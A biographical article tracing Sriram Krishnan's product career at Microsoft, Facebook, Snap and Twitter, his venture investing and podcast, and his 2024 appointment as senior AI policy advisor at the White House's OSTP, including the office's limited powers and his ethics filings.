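# Sriram Krishnan's career before the White House and his appointment as senior AI policy advisor

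## Product work at Microsoft, Facebook, Snap and Twitter, 2007 to 2019

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American product manager, investor and podcast host who served as the White House's senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. President-elect Donald Trump named him to the post on 22 December 2024.

Krishnan worked as a product manager until he became a full-time investor. Product managers decide what software should do and what the team should build next, while engineers write the code. This division of work makes individual credit hard to assign, as does the number of people who work on a product used by millions. The strongest claims about Krishnan's role come from his own LinkedIn page or from biographies for conferences and professional networks.

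### Microsoft and Yahoo

Krishnan started at Microsoft in India in 2005, two years earlier than profiles usually say. Writing as Sriram, he announced in a June 2005 blog post that he had joined the company a couple of weeks before, and he told a reader that it was his first job and that he was still waiting for his university results (Sriram, 2005). He worked at the India Development Center in Hyderabad and described office life there in another post on Microsoft's blog site. His team made Visual Studio for Devices, the part of Microsoft's Visual Studio program that developers used to write and test software for the smartphones and pocket computers of the day. Robison (2022), in *Twitter’s next CEO could be this 6-foot-6 VC who loves pro wrestling*, describes him as "running Visual Studio", which seems exaggerated for a new graduate on one of its teams.

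Krishnan moved to the United States in 2007. He came on an L-1 visa, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*, and became a US citizen in 2016. An L-1 lets a company transfer an employee from a foreign office to an American one, so his job in Hyderabad made him eligible. His visa and citizenship mattered later, when his appointment set off a dispute over immigration.

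In America he worked on Popfly, a Microsoft website for assembling small web programs without writing code. The author page of his publisher O'Reilly, *Sriram Krishnan*, credits him with Popfly's advanced search and a distributed cache, which keeps copies of often-requested data on several machines so that the site can respond faster. He then moved to Windows Azure, which rents out computing power and storage in Microsoft's data centres so that businesses can run software without buying servers. He was involved with Azure before its public announcement in 2008, according to *Programming Windows Azure* (2010), a review on a Microsoft blog.

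Zack's post *Windows Azure Programming Book*, also on a Microsoft blog, gives the most specific account of Krishnan's work on Azure. Krishnan ran the feature teams that built the "service management APIs", Azure's geographical capabilities and several pieces of back-end infrastructure. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program uses to operate another. Azure's management APIs let customers use programs to start, stop and configure their rented machines instead of clicking through a website.

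He also wrote a manual for the service, *Programming Windows Azure*, which O'Reilly published in June 2010. It runs to 368 pages. The first half teaches readers to write and host code on Azure and the second half covers ways of storing data there, according to the bookseller's listing, Magers & Quinn's *Programming Windows Azure* (2010). The book is probably better evidence of what he knew than any of his job titles, because anyone can read it. (His author page does add, cheerfully, that his day job no longer involved writing code.)

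It is less clear when Krishnan left Microsoft. Axios reports that he spent just over six years in Seattle from 2007, which would run to 2013, but Business Standard reports that he moved from Seattle to Palo Alto in 2011. The earlier date leaves more time for his job at Yahoo, where he worked on the cloud team, according to a LinkedIn page cited in Adweek's *Snapchat Just Hired One of the Founders of Facebook's $1 Billion Ad*. Little else is on record about his time there. *Sriram Krishnan* (2021), the investor Marc Andreessen's later post welcoming him to his firm, names the four great companies of Krishnan's product career and omits Yahoo.

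### Facebook and the Audience Network

Krishnan joined Facebook in 2013, as the company was learning to make money on phones. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Facebook mobile ad dream* that mobile advertising brought in $1.3 billion in the first quarter of 2014, up from $377 million a year earlier, and made up nearly 60% of Facebook's revenue. On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced the Audience Network, which placed its advertisers' ads in other companies' apps. Google had run a similar network for five years and dominated the market.

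Suppose a games company wants people to install its new game.

1. The games company buys a campaign through Facebook, as it would for ads in Facebook's own app. The launch post by Qian (2014), in *Introducing Facebook's Audience Network*, put the number of such advertisers at over a million.
2. Someone opens another company's app, say a music app, that has room for an ad. Facebook uses what it knows about that person to choose one likely to interest them.
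3. The ad appears inside the music app.
4. The games company pays Facebook, which passes most of the money to the owner of the music app and keeps the rest.

At first the network carried only ads that encouraged people to install an app or use one more often. Such ads suit a new network because advertisers can count the installs.

Krishnan explained the third step in a sponsored Digiday article, *Facebook’s Audience Network puts native ads everywhere (and publishers are on board)*. He was interested in "native" ads, which match the look of the app around them. In an app that shows a list, the ad is another list item, and in an app where people swipe, they can swipe the ad too. Facebook supplied the picture and text through an API, and the app's own engineers did the layout. Publishers without time for that could use a standard unit and let Facebook reshape the ads. Krishnan's example was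 the song-recognition app Shazam, whose ad network revenue had risen 37%, though a promotional article is a weak source for such a figure. The format did catch on. Murphey (2016) reported in *Audience Network for Mobile Web*, which announced the network's extension from apps to mobile websites, that native ads made up over 80% of the ads it showed by January 2016.

The same month, Bowles (2016) reported in *Evolution of LiveRail & Audience Network* that the network had reached "a $1B annual run rate for advertising spend" in the last quarter of 2015, a figure that has been associated with Krishnan ever since. A run rate is a yearly figure scaled up from a shorter period. Advertisers spent about $250 million that quarter, or $1 billion at an annual rate. The total for 2015 was probably lower, because the number of apps in the network had grown tenfold in a year and spending in the earlier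 quarters was presumably much smaller.

Bowles wrote that the bulk of the billion went to publishers and that Facebook recorded only the remainder as net revenue. "The bulk" must mean more than half, so Facebook's own share was below $125 million for the quarter, or under $500 million a year at that pace. Later descriptions omit this distinction. Adweek called the network "a $1 billion business", and *Sriram Krishnan*, a biography from the diaspora organisation Indiaspora, says it grew into "a multi-billion dollar revenue effort". That may be true of the years after Krishnan left, but the 2015 figures don't support it.

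Advertisers disagreed about how well the network worked, according to AdExchanger's *Why Atlas And Audience Network Survived Facebook’s Foray Into Ad Tech*. The agency Performics found that it hurt campaigns aimed at sales, and complained that buyers couldn't see where their ads ran. Nanigans, a Facebook marketing partner, had switched it on for 59% of its clients and found that it generally matched or beat ads on Facebook itself. These findings are compatible, since Nanigans measured clicks and app installs, which Facebook designed the network to produce, while Performics cared about what people bought afterwards.

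Krishnan's LinkedIn page listed him as the network's founder. Adweek used the same word in its article but wrote "one of the founders" in the headline, and Facebook confirmed to Adweek only that he was leaving. The safest version seems to be MediaPost's, relayed from the technology site Re/code, that he "helped launch" the network and had been running it. LinkedIn also credits him with Facebook's "deeplink" ads, which open a particular page inside an app that the user already has.

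### Snap

Krishnan left for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in February 2016. Snapchat confirmed the hire to Adweek, which reported that he was on the growth and revenue team. Snap took in just $59 million in 2015 but promised investors about $300 million for 2016 in a leaked pitch deck, according to Ingram (2016), in *Snapchat Rolls Out Its Latest Weapon in the War to Own Mobile*. Until then, it had sold video ads that it made in-house for a fairly small range of advertisers, reportedly at up to $60 per thousand views.

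Direct-response ads are meant to get people to do something immediately that the advertiser can count, whereas a brand ad succeeds if people remember the name. On Snapchat, viewers saw a short vertical video and could swipe up to visit a website without leaving the app, or to download an app from Apple's or Google's store.

The ads API, which Snap opened on 13 June 2016, let advertisers buy such ads through software from outside firms like TubeMogul and Adaptly. Snap sold the space through an automated auction, Marketing Dive reported. Snap said it would review every ad, and approved ads ran between the Stories (short-lived collections of photos and videos) in a user's stream. Prices were lower than for the custom ads, but Snap could now serve many more buyers without a salesperson for each.

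Sources differ on how much of this work was Krishnan's. CoinDesk's *Sriram Krishnan*, a conference biography, says that he "created and oversaw" mobile ad products including Snap's direct-response business. Recode, as quoted in The News Minute's *Former Facebook and Snapchat executive Sriram Krishnan joins Twitter as Senior Director*, said that he "helped build out" the ads API. Recode's description fits the dates better, at least for the API: Snap had been working on the programme since the beginning of 2016, before Krishnan joined, and opened it less than four months after he arrived. James Douglas, who ran a social marketing agency, told AdExchanger that the first version "wasn't robust enough" and that Snap had prudently restricted it to a few partners. The number of partners later rose to 15 as Snap prepared to go public.

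Krishnan left Snap before it went public. He announced his departure on 19 February 2017, less than two weeks before the planned listing on 2 March, and said he wanted to move back to San Francisco, according to Business Insider's *Snap just lost a key ad exec weeks before its IPO* (2017).

### Twitter and the growth claim

On 2 October 2017 Krishnan joined Twitter as senior director of product, reporting to Keith Coleman, the head of product. He was initially responsible for the home timeline, direct messages and search, and his Indiaspora biography also lists trends, events, onboarding and audience growth. After years of working on advertising, he was now responsible for what ordinary users saw. Twitter's user count had not grown between the first and second quarters of 2017.

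The home timeline is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Machine-learning models help fill it by predicting what each person will want to read. The product team decides what the models should optimize for, tests changes on some users and keeps the ones that bring people back. Search finds what a user asks for, and the trends list shows subjects that many people have suddenly started posting about. Onboarding covers everything between signing up and having a timeline worth reading, which is difficult on Twitter because a newcomer may not know whom to follow. In the third quarter of 2019, the company was letting new users pick a language at sign-up and testing a way to follow a topic, such as K-pop, instead of an account.

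Some profiles credit Krishnan with driving user growth of about 20% a year at Twitter. The first two rows below come from the company's shareholder letters for the second quarter of 2019 (Twitter, 2019) and the third (Twitter, 2019). The third row is from Bloomberg's *Twitter beats revenue, user growth estimates in fourth quarter* (2020), and the last is from Fortune (2021). All the figures are counts of people who logged in on a given day through a site or app able to show ads. Twitter defined this measure itself, so it is hard to compare with other companies' figures.

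| Quarter | Daily users | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2019 | 139 million | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2019 | 145 million | 17% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 152 million | 21% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 192 million | 26% |

Twitter's audience growth passed 20% only in the last quarter of 2019. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called that quarter's rate "our highest reported" on the earnings call, according to Statement Dog's transcript, *推特 (TWTR) 2019 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Krishnan's biographies say he left in 2019 but don't give the month, so his tenure included at most one quarter of growth above 20%, and none if he left before October. The Indiaspora biography's more careful claim of "multiple quarters of double digit % audience growth" up to 145 million daily users, the third-quarter figure, is accurate.

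It is less clear whether Krishnan drove the growth. Robison, writing when Krishnan was back at Twitter to help Elon Musk after the 2022 takeover, noted that his LinkedIn page linked to a CNBC article about the company's biggest quarterly user growth. In the article, finance chief Ned Segal credited "product improvements", referring to the company's work in general. In 2019 as a whole, Twitter added 26 million daily users to the roughly 126 million it had at the start of the year. Segal said in remarks quoted by Social Media Today that more than half of the increase was "directly tied to product improvements". Product changes of every kind therefore account for more than ten percentage points of the 21% growth. In its shareholder letters, Twitter attributed other growth to organic causes and, to a lesser extent, marketing.

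Krishnan's teams were presumably responsible for much of those ten points, because the improvements Twitter singled out, better timelines and easier sign-up, were part of his job. But many engineers built the models, and notifications, which Twitter always mentioned alongside the timeline in its letters, don't appear in any list of his responsibilities. Growth also sped up after he left. Twitter added 40 million daily users in 2020, and it again credited product improvements, along with the presidential election and the pandemic.

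## Investing at Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast and the Twitter takeover

After leaving Twitter, Krishnan moved from building products to investing in companies. On 3 February 2021, Marc Andreessen announced that Krishnan was joining his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), as a general partner.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Its general partners choose the companies and often sit on their boards. The firm profits if a company later sells shares to the public or is bought. Most companies never reach either point, so a few big successes have to make up for the rest, and those take years. In Forkast's *Why a16z chose London for its first non-US office*, an interview from late 2023, Krishnan said the firm's horizon was seven to ten years. He stayed for about four, so his record as an investor is still incomplete.

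Axios dates the hire to late 2020. The two dates may be compatible, because Krishnan had already spent nine months consulting for the firm on what Andreessen called "an important new community project", and the partners could have decided to hire him before announcing it. Andreessen's reasons for choosing him were his senior jobs at three big social platforms, his advice to founders at companies such as Figma and Notion, and his interview shows. He also praised Krishnan's habit of seeing the good in people. He said they had a running argument in which Andreessen called somebody terrible and Krishnan explained at length why the person wasn't, and that Krishnan was usually right. Praise is expected in a welcome post, but this one shows what the firm wanted. Krishnan joined the consumer team "to make social and other investments".

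### From consumer startups to crypto

His early posts for the firm, listed in a16z's *More About Sriram*, cover parking, travel, remote work and NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item). By 2023 he sat on the boards of Bitski, Hopin and Polywork, according to his CoinDesk biography. Bitski made tools for selling NFTs, Hopin ran online events and Polywork was a professional network.

By May 2022, Krishnan had moved to the firm's crypto team. That month, he and Chris Dixon, who led the crypto fund, announced in *Investing in Lightspark* (Krishnan and Dixon, 2022) that the firm was backing Lightspark, a bitcoin company. Soon afterwards, in *a16z VC on crypto criticism and their $4.5 billion bet*, the TechCrunch podcast Chain Reaction introduced Krishnan as a recent arrival on the team. The bet was the team's new fund, which came during a crypto crash.

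Krishnan still focused on social networks, but now looked for crypto versions of them. The podcast Bankless called him "a defector from Web2 to Web3". Web2 means services like Facebook and Twitter, where one company controls the software and the data. Web3 is the industry's name for services built on blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together so that no single company can alter them.

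Krishnan's favourite example was Farcaster, a social networking protocol, or shared set of rules for exchanging messages. He explained its appeal to Forkast by comparing it with email. Anyone can write a new program for reading Gmail, because email runs on open protocols, but nobody can write a new app for Instagram without Instagram's approval. One developer had built a version of Farcaster that looked more like Reddit, without needing permission. A user who fell out with Farcaster's founders could also move to another app on the same network, which Krishnan called the "right to exit".

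Andreessen Horowitz led a $30 million investment in Merkle Manufactory, the maker of Farcaster, in 2022, according to The Block's *Ex-Coinbase exec raises $30 million led by a16z*. Two years later, Merkle raised another $150 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Farcaster then had a little over 378,000 users, according to Fortune's *Haun Ventures, Coinbase and a16z invest $11 million in Neynar* (2024), which works out to a valuation of about $2,600 per user.

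That growth never came. In January 2026 Neynar, a company that sold tools to Farcaster developers, took over the network, and Merkle's co-founder Dan Romero said that Merkle would return the money it had raised, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both companies, having backed Neynar through its startup accelerator in 2024. The network stayed open, and one early backer insisted that "the tech is real, and it works", according to The Block's *Farcaster to repay $180 million to venture backers*. Most failed startups return much less to their investors, but a full refund still leaves a venture fund with no profit after years of waiting, on the kind of investment whose gains were supposed to pay for the others.

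Story Protocol did better at raising money. In *Investing in Story Protocol*, Krishnan traced his interest to the fan sites of his youth, where people wrote new stories about Batman or Harry Potter and neither they nor the original creators earned anything from it. Story planned to register creative works on a blockchain, record which later works borrowed from them, and share the rewards among the creators. The firm led three funding rounds for Story's maker, PIP Labs, including one of $80 million in 2024, according to DL News. The investments show the firm's confidence more than the product's success. Recording a work's origins on a blockchain doesn't make people who copy it elsewhere pay for it.

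### The London office

On 11 June 2023 the firm announced that Krishnan would run its first office outside the United States, in London. The reasons were mostly political. Dixon told Fortune (2023) that the Biden administration was "basically just trying to kill off the technology", and he thought Britain would be friendlier.

Dixon (2023) made the case for the move in *Expanding to the UK*. He argued that a crypto project usually begins as an ordinary startup run by its founders and later, if all goes well, becomes a network that nobody controls. He wanted rules that gave projects time to make this change. He believed that British regulators were willing to write them, and he liked their plan for a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who wanted to make Britain "the world's Web3 centre", contributed a supportive quotation to the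 announcement.

The British proposals resembled a bill from two Republican-led committees in the US House of Representatives, which Fortune thought unlikely to advance. In London, the firm could therefore get roughly the rules it wanted at home.

Krishnan moved to Britain with his family, and the office opened on 2 November 2023. There he planned to hold the next Crypto Startup School, a training programme for new companies. Its previous edition, in Los Angeles, had drawn more than 8,000 applications for 26 places.

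The office lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, after Krishnan had left, the firm said it would close it and concentrate on America because of the new administration's "strong policy momentum", according to BusinessCloud. It promised to keep investing in British companies. Krudy reports in *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* that the firm was still active in Europe in late 2026.

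The London office's closure is weak evidence of how well Krishnan ran it. The firm had gone to London to escape a hostile government in Washington, and Trump's victory removed that reason. The firm's founders had helped Trump win. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee and $12.5 million to a crypto one, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Krishnan.

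### How much of his investing was in AI

The record shows very little of Krishnan's investing at Andreessen Horowitz. The clearest case is Gensyn, a British company. The firm announced a $43 million investment in Gensyn on the same day it announced its London office.

Training a large AI model takes huge numbers of chips, and big technology companies own most of them. Gensyn wanted to let developers rent idle machines instead, from small data centres down to gaming computers and eventually phones. A blockchain would connect developers with the machines' owners, and a checking system would confirm that each machine had done its share of the work. a16z crypto's *Investing in Gensyn* put the possible gain at 10 to 100 times more computing power for machine learning. That was an investor's hope, and chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which is slower over home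 internet connections than inside a data centre. Krishnan was more careful, telling Forkast that "maybe someday you can harness the CPU under your desk".

Even Gensyn may not have been his deal. He described it as something "we" had done, and Kando, a company database, lists his colleague Ali Yahya as the firm's partner on the investment.

Krishnan's connection with Scale AI, which prepares data that other companies use to train their models, is older and less clear. Andreessen listed Scale among the companies whose founders Krishnan had coached or advised. A later biography, the Prairie Institute's *KRISHNAN Sriram*, describes him as a former personal investor in "several prominent tech companies" without naming any. He may well have owned a stake in Scale, but neither account confirms it.

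His biographies changed after he entered government. CoinDesk's from 2023 described him as investing in "crypto and early stage consumer startups", and the Prairie Institute's mentions only crypto. By 2026, when he was the White House's AI adviser, a Milken Institute biography described the London office as "focused on investing in AI and crypto". The Gensyn investment supports the mention of AI, though listing it before crypto somewhat overstates its importance to the office.

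### The podcast

Krishnan was probably better known as a host than as an investor. He had already started *The Observer Effect*, a series of written interviews that began with Andreessen. During the pandemic he and his wife, the technology entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, started the *Good Time Show* on Clubhouse, an app where a few people talk live in a virtual room while everyone else listens.

Elon Musk came on the show at the end of January 2021, and listeners quickly filled the room to its limit of 5,000. Krishnan's questions were gentle. In an exchange that Robison quotes, he suggested to Musk that "you might be the master of the memes" and asked how he had become so good at them. Musk, though a guest, was the tougher interviewer. He questioned Vlad Tenev, the head of the share-trading app Robinhood, about its decision to stop customers from buying shares in GameStop, a struggling retailer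 whose share price small investors had driven up. This was the closest the conversation came to public policy.

Andreessen Horowitz was a prominent backer of Clubhouse, as Axios notes. Andreessen took part in the show and announced Krishnan's hire days after Musk appeared on it. Whatever the couple's reasons for starting the show, it was bringing listeners to an app in which Krishnan's new employer owned a stake.

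The *Good Time Show* had more than 187,000 subscribers on Clubhouse by December 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, the skateboarder Tony Hawk and the composer A. R. Rahman appeared on it. In January 2022 the hosts signed with WME, a Hollywood talent agency, and that year they moved the show to YouTube. They later renamed it *The Aarthi and Sriram Show* and turned it into a podcast, which had passed a million downloads by early 2023. In 2023 they also made a deal with the American radio company iHeartMedia.

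### Helping Musk at Twitter

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. Andreessen Horowitz contributed $400 million, a little under 1% of the price, and Krishnan helped with the handover. He called the arrangement temporary and said he was still "very much in my day job" at the firm.

Robison counted Krishnan among Musk's main lieutenants, along with the investors David Sacks and Jason Calacanis and Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro. Krishnan was unusual in the group because he had worked at Twitter and knew how its products ran. Of the group, Sacks mattered most to Krishnan's later career, because Trump later put Sacks in charge of AI and crypto policy. Musk cut about half of Twitter's staff in those first weeks, but neither Robison nor Axios attributes any particular decision to Krishnan. Robison thought Krishnan might be auditioning for chief executive. Krishnan stayed at Andreessen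 Horowitz, and a year later Forkast still introduced him as an informal adviser to Musk.

Krishnan publicly defended the decision by Musk, Twitter's new owner, to sell blue check marks for $8 a month. Twitter had previously given them to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, and critics expected the change to bring a flood of spam. Krishnan called their objections "logically inconsistent" and believed that paid verification restored the "original spirit of the design".

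On content moderation, he objected to Twitter's old restrictions on discussing the coronavirus, including its origins. He wanted scientists' competing views debated and wrote in October 2022 that "what wasn't okay was people being removed from platforms for expressing a theory". This fairly narrow position rules out banning people for holding an unpopular hypothesis, but leaves open how a platform should handle harassment, or whether it may show a doubtful claim to fewer people without deleting it.

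A year into Musk's ownership, Krishnan told Forkast that product development at Twitter used to be frustrating and had become much faster. He mentioned longer posts and video uploads, and acknowledged that some of the changes wouldn't work. He had worked at Twitter before Musk bought it, which gives the comparison some weight, but his firm also had $400 million invested in the company under Musk.

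### His views on social media and AI

In a July 2023 New York Times essay, Krishnan predicted that people would have more, and more varied, places to talk online as decentralised networks such as Farcaster, Bluesky and Mastodon grew. These networks offer one answer to his complaint about moderation, because someone removed from one app can carry on through another. His firm had invested in Farcaster, but he also welcomed rivals that had nothing to do with blockchains. *Crypto venture capitalist forecasts future of decentralized social media*, in The Informer Post, quotes him telling Bankless that he liked the attention Mastodon was getting even though "I'm obviously a crypto maximalist". He also warned that decentralisation could bring chaos if managed badly, according to *Trump taps Sriram Krishnan for AI advisor role amid strategic shift*, a December 2024 article in the trade magazine CIO.

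The essay's argument about AI concerned training data. Companies train language models on text from the web, including years of questions and answers that people wrote for free on sites like Reddit and Stack Overflow. Chatbots can then answer questions that would once have sent people to those sites, so the sites lose visits and get nothing for the text. Krishnan wrote that large sites were responding with "the internet equivalent of raising the castle drawbridge", which annoyed their own users as well as the AI companies.

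He called for "a fundamentally different mechanism" for sites and AI assistants to exchange value, and otherwise expected "more raised drawbridges and more user protests". The passages that CIO quotes don't specify the mechanism, though the article mentions alliances between sites and possible legal or technical remedies. He seems to sympathize at least partly with the sites, which makes sense because he had spent most of the previous decade working for them.

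That autumn, he told Forkast that large language models cost so much to build that two or three companies had done most of the important work. He praised Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic but doubted that anyone wanted "two or three large players" to control AI, however decent the people in charge. He saw crypto as part of the remedy because it could reward many small contributors for training a model together, as Gensyn hoped to do.

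The other part was open source. Krishnan agreed with the interviewer that Llama, the family of models that Meta lets outsiders download and modify, was a great example, and he described himself as "very much pro decentralization and open-source". He gave the same reason as for Farcaster, that anyone with a laptop can join in without permission. But he said that people can inspect a crypto system's code and sometimes prove mathematically that it works, whereas language models are much harder to interpret, and he thought that problem still needed a lot of research.

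Llama is an awkward example for an argument against large players, because Meta, one of the largest, made it. Releasing a model lets more people use and adapt it, but building the next one still takes a budget like Meta's, unless distributed training works. Open models also complicate the bargain Krishnan wanted for websites. A site can ask OpenAI for a share of ChatGPT's revenue, but no single company collects the revenue from every copy of Llama.

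## How the appointment was made and what the post was

In late November 2024, three weeks after Trump won the presidential election, Krishnan announced that he would leave Andreessen Horowitz at the end of the year. He wrote that he would be "jumping all into something I've wanted to spend my energy on" and promised more detail "in the coming months", according to American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*.

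### From DOGE talks to an AI job

The technology news site The Information broke the story of his departure. It also reported that he had talked with Musk about joining DOGE, according to American Kahani's *Venture Capitalist Sriram Krishnan in Talks With Elon Musk*. Trump had just put Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy in charge of DOGE, which was then meant to be an advisory group outside the government. Bloomberg's *Krishnan to Leave Andreessen, Talks With Musk on Future Role* (2024) also reported the talks. Krishnan confirmed to Bloomberg that he was leaving, but the article doesn't say whether he confirmed the talks.

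Axios later wrote that Krishnan announced his departure before Trump had offered either him or Sacks a job. This is consistent with the DOGE reports, since Krishnan could have discussed DOGE with Musk, whom he had helped at Twitter, without having a job offer. Axios's account makes it unlikely that he left the firm to take the AI post. His promise of news in the coming months also suggests that he hadn't settled on a job.

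The AI post probably came through Sacks. Trump named Sacks his "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" on 5 December (Trump, 2024, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment*). "Czar" is an informal American word for an official who coordinates policy on one subject, and the title carries no legal powers. Krishnan later said that Sacks had recruited him, according to the Revolving Door Project. Most likely, Krishnan decided to leave, talked to Musk about DOGE, and then accepted an offer from Sacks in the 17 days between the two announcements, though Sacks may have approached him earlier.

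Sacks also had a practical reason to want a colleague, because someone had to cover the days he wasn't working for the government. He was staying at his firm, Craft Ventures, and had said that its legal agreements would probably stop him from working full-time for the government. He therefore became a special government employee, who may serve at most 130 days a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024).

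### What Trump announced

Trump named Krishnan senior policy advisor for AI at OSTP on Sunday 22 December, in one of several Truth Social posts that weekend filling science and technology jobs. Trump wrote that Krishnan would work to keep the United States ahead in AI and "help shape and coordinate" the government's policy on it. He would work closely with Sacks and with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

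American leadership was a broad goal, and the announcement gave no way of measuring it. Krishnan was evidently junior to Sacks, since Trump had written that Sacks would "guide policy" and that Krishnan would "help shape and coordinate" it.

AI policy needs coordination because no single department runs it. The Commerce Department, for example, controls exports of advanced chips, while the Defense Department buys AI for the military. One department's decisions can easily undercut another's, and someone in the White House has to notice and get them to agree.

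The President's Council is a panel of outside scientists and executives who advise the president. Trump had already chosen Sacks to lead it, so working with the council also meant working with Sacks.

The announcement didn't mention crypto, although Krishnan had spent his last years at Andreessen Horowitz investing in it. Sacks was in charge of both AI and crypto, and Trump chose Bo Hines, a former Republican congressional candidate, to run a separate council on digital assets.

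*Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that most of the others named that weekend had worked in government before. The table also includes Sacks for comparison.

| Person | Job announced | Senate confirmation | Earlier government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, head of the President's Council | No | None known |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | Yes | Chief technology officer at OSTP, then acting under secretary of defense |
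| Lynne Parker | Executive director of the President's Council, counselor to the OSTP director | No | Deputy chief technology officer and head of OSTP's AI office |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Yes | Assistant to a defense secretary |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy advisor for AI at OSTP | No | None known |

### The powers of the office

Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office helps set priorities for federal research spending and brings departments together to agree on common plans. It can't regulate AI companies or give orders to other departments.

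Suppose Krishnan wanted to make it easier to sell AI chips to a friendly country. He could write a proposal, call a meeting of the officials concerned and recommend the change to the president, but the Commerce Department would have to write the new rule. If Commerce objected, Krishnan couldn't overrule it, and the president or someone the president trusted would have to settle the argument. The influence of an adviser in this position depends largely on his access to those people, so the instruction to work closely with Sacks probably mattered more to Krishnan than his title.

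OSTP is also small. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) lists 21 full-time employees at the time of the inspection. It also counts 128 confidential financial disclosures, presumably including many from part-time advisers and staff on loan from other departments, so more than 21 people worked there. Even so, Krishnan had no large organisation to support him, and most of the people who would carry out an AI policy worked outside OSTP.

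Krishnan's title seems to have been new, though some of the work was not. OSTP had set up a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office during Trump's first term, and Parker, its first director, stayed through the first half of Joe Biden's presidency. The main change in 2024 was that Sacks's newly created post put a venture capitalist from outside OSTP in charge of AI policy. Krishnan therefore answered to both Sacks and Kratsios, the head of OSTP.

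Krishnan didn't need Senate confirmation. The law that established OSTP allows up to four associate directors whom the Senate must confirm, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, but he was not one of them. He could therefore start work in January 2025 without a public hearing where senators could question him about his views on AI or his investments.

Sources give his title differently. A 2025 biography from the Milken Institute, a think tank that runs conferences, calls him senior policy advisor for AI at OSTP, as Trump did. Its 2026 biography calls him "Senior White House Policy Advisor" and omits OSTP. Both titles are defensible, because OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, which people usually call the White House. He also reportedly joined the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, in 2026, which may explain the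 later wording.

### How people judged the choice

Discussion of the appointment soon turned to Krishnan's views on immigration, so his fitness for AI policy got less attention. Some of the early praise came from India. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, recalled finding Krishnan's programming blog in 2004 and wanting to hire him, but learning that Microsoft already had. The columnist Sadanand Dhume joked that America could more easily give Krishnan a senior White House job than India's prime minister could make him a joint secretary in an obscure ministry. Another commentator, Kiran Kumar S, thought American presidents had an advantage because they can appoint experts from anywhere, while Indian prime ministers mostly have to choose politicians and career officials.

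These two praised the American system as much as they praised Krishnan, and they saw his coming from outside government as an advantage. Their view has some merit. Product managers spend much of their time persuading engineers and salespeople who don't report to them to follow one plan, which is somewhat like coordinating departments. Krishnan also knew many of the people who ran the companies involved, from his investing and the podcast.

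But departments have their own laws, budgets and committees in Congress, and Krishnan had never worked in a department. Kratsios and Parker had, so his inexperience was less of a problem for the team than if he had run AI policy alone. His technical background was also a partial fit, since he had managed products that relied on machine learning but hadn't built large language models or studied their risks.

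His ties to investors are a more serious objection. Trump also chose Scott Kupor, another former Andreessen Horowitz partner, to run the federal personnel office, and Marc Andreessen was reportedly helping to find staff for the administration. Fortune (2025) called it "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways". An adviser may favour his old firm's interests without any corrupt intent, because he has come to see the subject as his colleagues do. For example, Krishnan argued in 2023 that two or three large companies shouldn't control AI. That may well be right, but it also suits a firm that makes its money from startups. However, most people who know the AI industry well enough to advise a president have worked for it or invested in it. The usual remedy is to make such advisers disclose what they own and sell whatever conflicts with the job.

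### What he owned and what he sold

Very little about Krishnan's finances is public. General partners usually get a share of their funds' profits and can keep receiving it for years after they leave. Krishnan had also made personal investments. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the decision or ask for a waiver.

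The Office of Government Ethics lists two certificates of divestiture for Krishnan at OSTP, numbered 37 and 38 for 2025, so he evidently planned to sell some assets. A certificate lets an official postpone the tax he would normally owe immediately on a gain, if he puts the money into neutral investments such as government bonds or a diversified fund. The ethics office issues one before the sale, and only if it finds the sale reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules.

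Ethics officials must therefore have thought that some of his holdings, or his family's, were a problem. The list doesn't name the assets, and a certificate doesn't prove that he sold them. He seems to have acted fairly promptly, though. The certificate numbers for 2025 run past 300, and Kratsios, who became director that March, has numbers 62 and 63.

The tax law that provides for the certificates excludes special government employees, so Krishnan, unlike Sacks, must have been a regular government employee.

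No public financial disclosure report or ethics agreement (a written promise to sell particular assets or stay out of particular decisions) has come to light for Krishnan. ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials*, a database of disclosures from 1,573 appointees, includes Kratsios but apparently not Krishnan.

This doesn't mean he broke a rule. Only some officials have to file in public, and according to the inspection report on OSTP, none of its new staff below the Senate-confirmed level had to do so between January 2024 and July 2025. He may have filed a confidential report, which only ethics officials see. The inspectors looked at 15 such reports from newcomers in 2025 and found no conflict that OSTP had failed to deal with, though his may not have been among them. Or he may have filed through the White House itself, which has posted reports by some of its staff. One is the *Public Financial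 Disclosure Report* of Sherk (2025), who was joining as a special assistant for domestic policy.

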